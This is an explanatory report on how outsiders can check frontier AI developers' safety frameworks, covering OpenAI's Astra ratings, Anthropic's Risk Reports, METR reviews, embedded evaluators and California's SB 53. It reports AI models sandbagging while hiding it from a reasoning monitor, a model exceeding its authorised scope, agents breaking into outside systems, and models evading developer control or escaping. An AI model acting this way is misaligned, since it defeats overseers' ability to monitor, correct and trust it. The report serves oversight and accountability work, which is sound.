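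OpenAI says in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it reached its conclusion the night before, after several days of tests. It published no scores, which is understandable at such short notice. But it gave a date, the threshold it was applying and the precautions it was taking, so outsiders could compare its later conduct with that statement.

The pauses are harder to match to the framework's requirement that OpenAI halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate protections. OpenAI never announced a complete halt. After the Hugging Face incident, it paused reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks. Many Astra training runs and tests were still on hold on 18 August, but others continued because they met the new security requirements. On 28 August, OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra.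 Four days later, it rated Astra Critical and announced in the same post that the safeguards were sufficient for release.

OpenAI therefore never publicly considered Astra Critical and its safeguards insufficient at the same time. The company may have served the rule's purpose by setting stricter requirements before it was sure it needed them, or it may have delayed the rating until the rating no longer required a halt. The published record is consistent with both explanations because OpenAI's statements describe individual controls but do not identify a dated Critical standard.

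### The evidence for the Critical rating

OpenAI published much more evidence for the rating itself. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in V8, a widely used JavaScript engine. OpenAI warns that the score may be inflated because Astra's training data may have included old flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled and used a different published flaw. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it used two zero-days, which are flaws that nobody had reported.

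In the most relevant tests, OpenAI's security experts supervised Astra but could not give it ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break out of a browser's protections. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the usual security features, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

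An outside security company, Irregular, got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra also found zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a "fully hardened" target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI published this result in the system card but didn't explain how it fits with the rating. Perhaps Irregular has a stricter definition of "hardened", or gave the model less time. The threshold defines neither "hardened" nor how many systems count as "many". The vagueness did little harm here because OpenAI chose the more cautious rating, but with the next model, OpenAI could use the same result to justify a lower one.

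The biology results in the same system card are easier to check because OpenAI published a cutoff for each test. These are the four tests for the High level, with scores in percent. In the last column, OpenAI counts each refusal as a correct answer, in case the model was able to give one.

| Test | Cutoff | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31 | 55.8 | 63.1 |
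| Published laboratory protocols | 54 | 41.4 | 45.4 |
| Hands-on knowledge | 80 | 63.3 | 90.0 |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4 | 48.4 | 63.5 |

OpenAI counts Astra as above the cutoff on three of the four tests and treats it as High. Without the adjustment for refusals, the count would be two. Readers can see the effect of that adjustment, but OpenAI doesn't say how many tests a model has to pass to be treated as High. It gives no comparable cutoffs for its cybersecurity tests, so readers know how well Astra did but not how much worse it could have done and still been rated Critical.

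### The decision to release Astra

OpenAI's first two statements about Astra don't name anyone who made the decisions. In the system card, OpenAI adds that an internal Safeguards Report informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and leadership's determination that the safeguards were sufficient for launch, but it doesn't disclose what the group recommended. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can recommend anything from approving a release to doing more tests or adding protections. It might have unanimously recommended release, or recommended conditions that leadership rejected.

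The company also gave little notice of the release. On 1 September, it declined to give a date for making Astra broadly available, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). It announced the release two days later, and at first only a small group of testers had access to the most advanced cyber abilities. The system card came out on the day of the release, so nobody outside the company could have used it to object beforehand.

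The most candid part of the launch documents is the disclosure that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a short launch-day post, lists this among its most important points, and the system card gives the details. When testers told the models to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide it, a monitor that read only their written reasoning caught less than 11 percent of Astra's deliberately bad answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

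OpenAI stresses that Astra was following instructions in these tests, and that in other tests it broke security rules less often than its predecessor. Still, OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that covertly underperformed. Self-reporting could therefore mislead even when the company is honest, since a system card could accurately report a score that understates what the model can do.

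In November, OpenAI rated a second model, GPT-6 Cyber, as Critical and released it to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. For both models, safeguards and access limits mattered more in practice than the duty to halt development.

### The release that OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' summary of that report, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Seven weeks later, OpenAI briefly mentioned the model in *Managing frontier AI risk* as one it had held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

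The decision may be the best evidence that OpenAI's safety process can stop a product, but the company published far less about it than about the release of Astra. OpenAI has promised to publish its reasons for major deployments but not for decisions against deploying, and a model that isn't released may never get a system card.

The missing results would also help outsiders understand the decision to release Astra. Suppose Astra had exceeded its authority in 1 of every 1,000 test tasks and GPT-6.1 Astra in 5. Since OpenAI released the first and held back the second, readers could infer that its limit lay between those two rates, even if OpenAI never published it. Without such figures, they know only which model OpenAI considered good enough to release.

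OpenAI has reasons to say little about a product it may still release. A detailed account of how the model overstepped could embarrass the company and help competitors or attackers. A short notice with the date, the type of test and the body that made the decision would carry much less risk.

### Reasons for withholding information

Anthropic lists four grounds for redacting a Risk Report, and says the list is incomplete: legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. Legal obligations include Anthropic's contracts with other companies, so it has some control over how much it must later withhold. Intellectual property is the broadest ground, since details of how Anthropic trains a model can be both a trade secret and important to the model's safety.

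In the Astra system card, OpenAI mostly cites security as its reason for withholding information. It keeps the full Safeguards Report private because parts of it could help attackers. It withholds the scenarios it uses to study biological attacks, but has shown them to selected outsiders. It also doesn't name the browser or operating system that Astra broke into, because they may still contain the flaws Astra exploited.

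That last reason is strong but temporary. After the developers have fixed the flaws and users have had time to update, OpenAI could name both products, and security experts could judge whether they were the kind of hardened, critical systems the framework describes. Companies could give such redactions a review date. A method for making a weapon more dangerous would have to stay secret for much longer.

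### The cost of admitting a lapse

Companies choose which tests to run and which results to publish, so a self-report can be accurate and still leave out what matters most. The four lapses Anthropic reported from 2024 were mostly minor. Readers can't tell from the list whether no serious lapses occurred, the company's review missed them, or it reported only those that would do it little damage. OpenAI's admission about monitoring was more damaging, but it came after the Hugging Face break-in had made the subject hard to avoid.

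Companies are also penalised for candour. If two companies each miss a testing deadline and only one admits it, critics can quote the admission, and that company appears to have the worse record. Comparing companies by counting their disclosed lapses therefore rewards those that stay silent. A company that has never published a review of its own compliance has supplied no evidence, and graders shouldn't treat that as a clean record.

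One way to reduce the penalty would be for every developer to answer the same questions at regular intervals, such as whether it missed a scheduled test, used a model before its safeguards were ready, or overruled its safety advisers. Each would have to answer even when the answer was no. An employee, a regulator or a leak could later expose a false "no", whereas a company that was never asked can say it never denied what happened.

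## What outside commentators and reviewers can see

Outside commentators check what companies write about themselves, working from the same public texts as any other reader, and can publish whatever they conclude. Reviewers also see unpublished material, but the company usually chooses them, decides how much to show them and may limit what they publish.

### Three readings of the public texts

Commentators often agree about what a framework leaves out but disagree about what follows from it. When Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in version 3.0 of its framework, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, initially disliked the change but later came to support it. They thought Anthropic had three options if it couldn't make its next models safe enough. It could keep the pledge and pause, and by its own account fall behind less careful developers.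 It could keep the pledge but use the old policy's exception for careless competitors, which would give it a reason to argue that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. Or it could drop the pledge and explain why. They preferred the third option because they think being honest about limits is better than making a promise the company won't keep.

This argument assumes that Anthropic would not have paused. Williams and Freund thought a pause unlikely, but nobody can establish from public texts whether Anthropic would have paused. If there was a modest chance of a pause, giving up the pledge had a downside. Williams and Freund partly accept this, acknowledging that a report that calls the risk unacceptable but still justifies a release won't cause the alarm that a pause would.

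They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their promises without publishing more in return. That may still happen, but such clauses existed before version 3.0. OpenAI's clause on lowering its safeguards dates from April 2025, ten months earlier. Williams and Freund would have liked Anthropic to make more commitments that hold whatever its rivals do, such as a minimum budget for its Roadmap goals, or board approval before it releases a model above a certain capability.

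In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer judge five frameworks from before May 2025 much more harshly. They think the gaps in the documents reflect real inadequacies in the companies' plans. They wrote for a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about superintelligent AI, but they speak only for themselves.

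The reviewers sometimes restore qualifiers that a company left out. Where Anthropic wrote that its baseline safeguards were appropriate for all its current models, they insert "we believe". The qualifier matters because a test shows only the least a model can do, and someone may get more out of it later. They argue that none of the five companies adequately accounts for the possibility that tests miss a dangerous ability.

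Collman and colleagues also found a contradiction in Anthropic's policy. The company promised to make a compelling case that it wasn't overlooking any substantial threat, but left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it didn't yet understand the danger well enough. They think a company in that position should estimate the risk anyway and admit how uncertain the estimate is. They also want each company to estimate its total risk, including from dangers nobody has thought of, and then either stop or explain why it is worth continuing. Anthropic's Risk Reports now go some way towards meeting the last of these demands, though they don't have to include numbers.

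The third analysis dates from 2024, when only Anthropic and OpenAI had safety frameworks. *Scaling AI Safely*, which the Federation of American Scientists submitted to the US standards agency NIST, compares the two using nine criteria. The federation thought the frameworks did more good than harm, but found them underspecified and not cautious enough. For example, OpenAI's highest risk level for autonomy included a model that could copy itself out of the company's systems despite current security. OpenAI promised to apply safeguards to such a model, but the other safeguards are useless if the model can escape. The federation therefore wanted OpenAI not to train or keep a model that came close to this level.

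The federation also noted that neither company had stated a risk tolerance. SaferAI later found the same for all twelve companies. The federation warned that if companies looked careful, there might be less pressure to pass laws, and that private promises can't replace those laws.

### From a gap on paper to a gap in practice

Collman and colleagues support their inference by arguing that companies have a strong reason not to make an honest estimate of the total risk. They expect that such an estimate would put off investors and alarm lawmakers.

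Careful companies also leave things out of their frameworks, because a public promise limits what they can do later and details may help attackers. Suppose that 90 of every 100 companies with a poor plan omit a safeguard from their framework, and so do 60 of every 100 with a good plan. If an observer initially thinks the two kinds of plan equally likely, finding the omission should raise their estimate of the chance of a poor plan from 50 to 60 percent (90 out of 150). That justifies asking the company about the omission, but little more. If every company omits an item, as all twelve did with risk tolerance, the omission can't help an observer tell good plans from poor ones.

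In one case, Anthropic did more than its safety framework required. GovAI correctly objected that the framework required outside review of a Risk Report only under narrow conditions, but METR reviewed part of the first Risk Report even though those conditions had not been met.

In an essay, Collman and colleagues pointed out that Google DeepMind's framework didn't explain how the company would monitor models during training. About a year later, OpenAI disclosed a similar gap in its own monitoring practice. Collman and colleagues hadn't predicted a failure at OpenAI, but the question they raised about Google DeepMind was worth asking every developer.

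### Who notices a dropped promise

Commentators can also learn more than the text contains by asking the company. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its third level of safeguards. It had earlier dropped its promise to define the fourth level by that point. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the main version history didn't flag the change. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to a later revision.

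After publication, Obsolete clarified that a marked-up file linked from the same page discussed the change. Anthropic added that its current policy defined capability thresholds for the fourth level. But the original promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", and Obsolete found no detailed ones in the current policy. The exchange made it clearer what Anthropic had dropped and where it had disclosed this.

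Commentators have also tracked changes to individual clauses over several years. In 2024, the Federation of American Scientists listed Anthropic's promise to plan for a pause, including financially, among the measures that made its policy more credible. Collman and colleagues later found that Anthropic had removed this promise. The Federation also criticised a clause that let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state racing towards a catastrophe, because the company could invoke it by pointing to any rival it considered reckless. According to GovAI, Anthropic then broadened the clause into the old policy's general exception for careless competitors.

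To track edits systematically, someone has to save each version before the company replaces it. Zhu's catalogue does this, but it appeared in 2026, so no one could use it to object to earlier changes when they were made.

Even when a company does what a critic asked, outsiders may not know whether the criticism was the reason. By mid-March 2026, GovAI had criticised the narrow conditions for outside review. In late April, Anthropic let its Long-Term Benefit Trust request a review of any Risk Report, but there is no reason for the change in the change log.

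### What Anthropic's policy promises reviewers

Anthropic has to commission a review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and is "significantly redacted", meaning that readers of the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Trust can each decide that a report is significantly redacted, so the executives can't prevent that finding. Employees who see the unredacted report could also object if they think the public version hides too much.

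Anthropic chooses the reviewers after consulting the board, and the Trust must approve the choice. Reviewers must know how tests for dangerous capabilities can mislead, for example when a model pretends to share its developer's aims. They must also have reasons to be candid, so Anthropic rules out teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on continued work with AI companies. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people doing the review and their managers may have a financial interest in Anthropic. Those people also cannot have a close personal relationship with anyone at the company.

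Reviewers see almost all of a report, because Anthropic may redact their copy only to obey the law or protect its legal rights, not merely because something is sensitive. It can divide a report among several reviewers, as long as at least one of them sees each section. The reviewers assess the evidence and reasoning, and whether the public redactions are reasonable. They may not reveal confidential information, such as a model's size or cost, but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

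The main weakness is the timing. Executives approve the report before it goes to the board and the Trust, and reviewers receive it within a week of the board and the Trust. Anthropic then asks reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days. A reviewer can therefore show that a decision was badly supported, but usually only after the company has made it. Anthropic plans to work towards finishing reviews before the board and the Trust consider the report.

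### METR's review of a Risk Report

METR has reviewed Anthropic's arguments about risk several times. METR (2025) had redacted and unredacted drafts of a pilot report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and METR (2026) had an unredacted copy of the later sabotage report on Opus 4.6. The most critical of these reviews, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), covers one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. In that section, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research.

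Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so an employee who put the chance at 40 percent would have given the same answer as one who put it at 1 percent.

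Anthropic reported that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold. Five had initially given a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted only those five to ask what they meant. According to Anthropic, they had either been thinking of a different threshold or changed their minds. But METR learned from private correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) describes this as counting a missing response as a negative one. The public report looked complete, and nobody could have discovered the error from it.

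METR also objected to the reasoning that ruling out full automation rules out the danger. AI systems that did all the engineering and experiments could greatly speed up progress even if humans still chose the direction of research. The table shows METR's verdicts on Anthropic's main claims.

| Anthropic's claim | METR on the reasoning | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 can't fully automate research in key fields and isn't close to doing so | Significant issues | Yes |
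| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Yes |
| The risk would also be very low if every developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Yes |

METR agreed with the overall conclusion but thought the report didn't contain enough evidence for it. METR relied partly on its own tests and partly on the fact that the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports that it was automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic couldn't have known this in February. METR's agreement is therefore good evidence that the model was safe in this respect, but not that Anthropic had adequate grounds when it made its decision.

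The review also shows how criticism can lead to a correction. METR shared its objections with Anthropic in March and April, then wrote a second version of its review reflecting the changes it expected Anthropic to make, including a clearer account of the missing answer. METR published both versions, so readers can see what the original report got wrong.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The February review began with a document Anthropic had already written, whereas an embedded evaluator would work inside the company and could investigate matters that no report mentions. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release is too late for some risks. A misaligned model might cause damage while only the company is using it, or interfere with the training of its successor. The risk also depends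 on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model.

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to host embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, the accord is one page long and doesn't explain how to conduct the reviews. An auditor might check whether a company followed its own rules, while an evaluator might test its models, and either would satisfy the promise.

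Within a week of the pledge, Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who can observe a model during training, follow decisions about it and speak to employees, but the two companies had not yet settled many of the details.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic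 encourages staff to share information with the evaluators as they would with a colleague, and that it may share architecture details if the need is strong enough.

Anthropic's outside evaluators work under three tiers of terms, and METR's are the most generous. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions. METR has similar publication rights and much wider access.

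On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had signed agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their work. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

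These are important subjects, but the access is narrower than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors and thinks the programme may satisfy the accord, but not Altman's earlier pledge.

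### When a review adds information

Internal messages matter because a company's formal documents may leave out disagreement. At the hypothetical company whose model scored 57 percent, one manager wanted to switch on the stricter safeguards. An evaluator who had only the test results and the final decision would not learn this, but one who could read messages or interview the managers in private might. Even broad access is of limited use if employees are afraid to talk. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, and two of them believe it was because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but the dispute alone may discourage other employees from talking to evaluators.

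An evaluator also has to be willing to offend the company, which is hard when the company can refuse to invite the evaluator back. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, acknowledged to Reuters that the risk of deterring developers from admitting outsiders had influenced how they wrote their report on the Hugging Face incident, though they stood by its findings. The Trust's approval makes it harder for Anthropic to pick a friendly reviewer, but Anthropic's policy requires that approval only for reviews of Risk Reports.

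Payment can create a similar problem. Anthropic pays Accenture and concedes that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). The two companies have also run a joint business group since December 2025 (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. METR accepts no payment for risk assessments, but it does take free model access and computing credits from AI companies.

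Anthropic's rules for reviewers of Risk Reports might not solve this. They exclude any team that depends entirely on AI companies, but Accenture doesn't. They also exclude any organisation with a financial interest in Anthropic, but don't specify whether a joint business counts as one. Under the first rule, a small nonprofit that charges nothing but works only with AI companies could be closer to exclusion than a consulting company with a large commercial interest in Anthropic's success. A common fund that all developers paid into, with somebody else appointing the evaluators, would deal with both problems better.

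A favourable review is stronger evidence when the reviewer was free to publish an unfavourable one. If three of ten reviews are unfavourable and the companies block those three, the public sees only the seven favourable ones. METR reviewed the February Risk Report under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could veto publication. But Anthropic let METR say publicly that the review was under way, so people would have noticed if it had never appeared. Anthropic made no redactions and let METR publish its criticism, which is some evidence that it wouldn't have used the veto lightly.

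Under the October terms, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute redactions without revealing the redacted material. Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that on 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict editorial control. Anthropic disputes that this describes all its discussions, and OpenAI says it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

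SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report, but as a first-tier evaluator it needs approval to publish. Anthropic's policy does not require this review. If it did, Anthropic could restrict only confidential information. A voluntary review can therefore give the public less assurance than a required one, even if the reviewer sees the same report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review.

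Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations may achieve little if their findings don't much influence a company's decisions. Under its policy, Anthropic asks reviewers for recommendations but doesn't have to follow them or answer them publicly. If it had to publish a reply to each recommendation, with a reason for any it rejected, outsiders could at least see which warnings it had chosen not to act on.

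## Legal duties to publish and report

A company can stop inviting reviewers or ignore their recommendations without breaking any law, but some laws require developers to publish safety information. California's SB 53, the first such law in the United States, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union has a code of practice.

SB 53 is the milder successor to a bill that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed in 2024. Critics of the earlier bill objected that it created new liability for harm caused by AI and required developers to build in a way to shut their models down (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). After the veto, Newsom convened a working group to draft a policy framework (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). He signed SB 53 in September 2025. It no longer required outside audits, but its sponsor,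 State Senator Scott Wiener, predicted that they could return under the next governor (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026).

### Whom the California law covers

California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The full text in AGORA, a database of AI laws, shows that later training also counts toward this threshold (*California SB 53*, 2025). For example, a model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and then another 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning is a frontier model, because the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶.

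The fuller duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning one whose gross revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up that earned $100 million last year and earns $2 billion this year is therefore not subject to them until January. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a basic transparency report and report incidents, but the civil penalties section covers only large developers.

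Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; without meaningful human oversight, carried out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

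### What the public can read

A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects:

- using national and international standards and industry best practice
- setting and assessing capability thresholds
- applying safeguards when a model reaches them
- reviewing the assessments and safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company
- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
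- updating the framework, and deciding when a changed model needs a new transparency report
- protecting unreleased model weights
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- making sure, through internal governance, that staff follow these processes
- managing catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, including models that get around oversight

The company must cover each subject, but the law sets no minimum level of detail or safety. A company could meet the requirement to cover third parties by explaining that it consults them when it sees fit.

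The law also requires the company to comply with the framework it publishes. Before 2026, a company that violated its framework had usually broken only a voluntary promise. Now the Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity.

A developer must publish a transparency report no later than the day it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report gives the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, and the company's website and a way to contact it. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far third-party evaluators were involved, and what else it did to follow its framework.

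This would probably require the invented company whose model scored 57 percent against a threshold of 60 to disclose more than the single sentence in its system card. A summary of results should arguably include the score, although the law doesn't define "summary". The company still wouldn't have to name the managers who made the decision or mention that one of them wanted stricter safeguards. If it used the model only internally, it wouldn't have to publish a transparency report, because the duty applies to deployment, which means making a model available to others.

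### What goes to the state in confidence

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and shares with the office.

Every frontier developer must also report critical safety incidents. The law counts four kinds of event:

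- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or removes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

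This definition leaves out some events that outsiders would want to know about. If thieves copy a model's weights, the developer doesn't have to report the theft under the first heading until somebody is hurt, and by then the thieves may have had the model for months. A model that breaks into another company's computers without injuring anyone, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, might also fall outside the definition, unless it deceived its own developer in the way the fourth heading describes.

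The developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*, a guide for company lawyers, notes that the law doesn't define "discover". If a monitoring system flagged suspicious behaviour on 1 March and engineers confirmed on 20 March that the model was deceiving them, the 15-day deadline could be 16 March or 4 April, depending on which date counts as the discovery.

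The public can't request these incident reports or the summaries on internal use, because both are exempt from California's public records law. The office may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government. From January 2027, it must also produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. Since the law covers only a handful of large companies, the office may have to leave out a lot of detail to keep them anonymous.

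Employees can give the state information that their company has left out. The law protects them if they have reasonable cause to believe they are disclosing a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

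These protections cover only employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. An engineer with other duties can still rely on California's general whistleblower law. The new protections also apply only to disclosures to certain recipients, such as the Attorney General, a federal authority or the employee's own manager, and not to journalists or outside evaluators. An employee who tells an embedded evaluator about a danger might therefore have less protection than one who tells the state.

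### Which gaps the duties close

Each duty deals with a different reason why outsiders can't tell whether a company kept its promises.

| Duty | What outsiders gain | What stays closed |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework and comply with it | The text of the promise, and a penalty for breaking it | What a vague term means; the company can still treat a "may" clause as optional |
| Publish a material modification and a justification within 30 days | The company's reason for the change | Changes the company considers immaterial; the old text, unless someone saved it |
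| Publish a transparency report | Summaries of the risk assessments and their results | Who decided, on what grounds, and who disagreed |
| Describe and justify each redaction | Notice that something is missing, where security allows | The redacted text, which the company must keep for five years |
| Send the state summaries on internal use | Nothing directly | The summaries |
| Report critical safety incidents | Anonymised information from 2027 | Which company and model were involved |
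| Make no materially false or misleading statements | Better grounds for trusting the company's public claims | False claims that the company made reasonably and in good faith |

The duty to justify changes should help most with unrecorded decisions, but the law doesn't define a "material modification". When Meta replaced its framework in 2025 with a text that covered fewer models, it published no account of the change. A large developer that did this now would probably have to explain it, because changing which models a framework covers is hard to call immaterial. A developer could more easily argue that a smaller edit was immaterial, such as the change from "most insider risk" to "basic insider risk" in a footnote to Anthropic's policy.

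The company makes the initial judgement about whether a change is material. If it decides the change isn't material, it publishes no justification, and the law doesn't require it to keep its old frameworks online for comparison. When it does publish a justification, the law sets no standard for how detailed the justification must be.

Companies may redact their published documents as necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. SB 53 doesn't give any state office a routine right to see the unredacted versions. The Attorney General could presumably demand them in an investigation, and they should still exist because of the five-year retention rule.

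### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. It was the first major AI company to publish such a plan, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic presents this document, not its Responsible Scaling Policy, as the framework the law requires.

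Anthropic can keep its legal duties separate from its voluntary goals because its legal framework and its Responsible Scaling Policy are two documents. If the policy were the legal framework, Anthropic could be fined for falling short of any promise in it, including those that go beyond what the law requires. It would also have to justify each material change within 30 days, which would be a burden because it revised the policy five times in 2026.

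The thresholds in version 3.0 of the policy no longer cover nuclear weapons. The compliance framework helps resolve part of the question this raises, since the first compliance framework covered nuclear risks, along with cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control.

The Frontier Compliance Framework is the document that legally binds Anthropic. Breaking a promise that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy probably doesn't violate SB 53. But the law also bans materially false or misleading statements, in any document, about how a company manages catastrophic risk, so Anthropic couldn't legally claim to have met a commitment it knew it had missed.

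The Attorney General might also argue that the policy is binding. SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework as documented technical and organisational protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. The policy arguably fits that definition, whatever Anthropic calls it. Anthropic could reply that the law requires "a" framework and that it has published one. No court appears to have decided the question.

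When Anthropic published its compliance framework, it argued that the law would prevent companies from quietly abandoning their transparency commitments as models become more powerful (Wu, 2025, *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law*). Two months later, it dropped the pause pledge from its voluntary policy. It explained why, but the law probably didn't require it to, because the protection Anthropic had described covers only promises in a company's compliance framework.

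### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute about whether a company had followed its own framework under SB 53 came in February 2026, just after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, this was the first model OpenAI had treated as High in cybersecurity at launch. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold, but chose to be cautious.

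The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, claimed that the release violated SB 53. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards to prevent models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The group said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before deployment.

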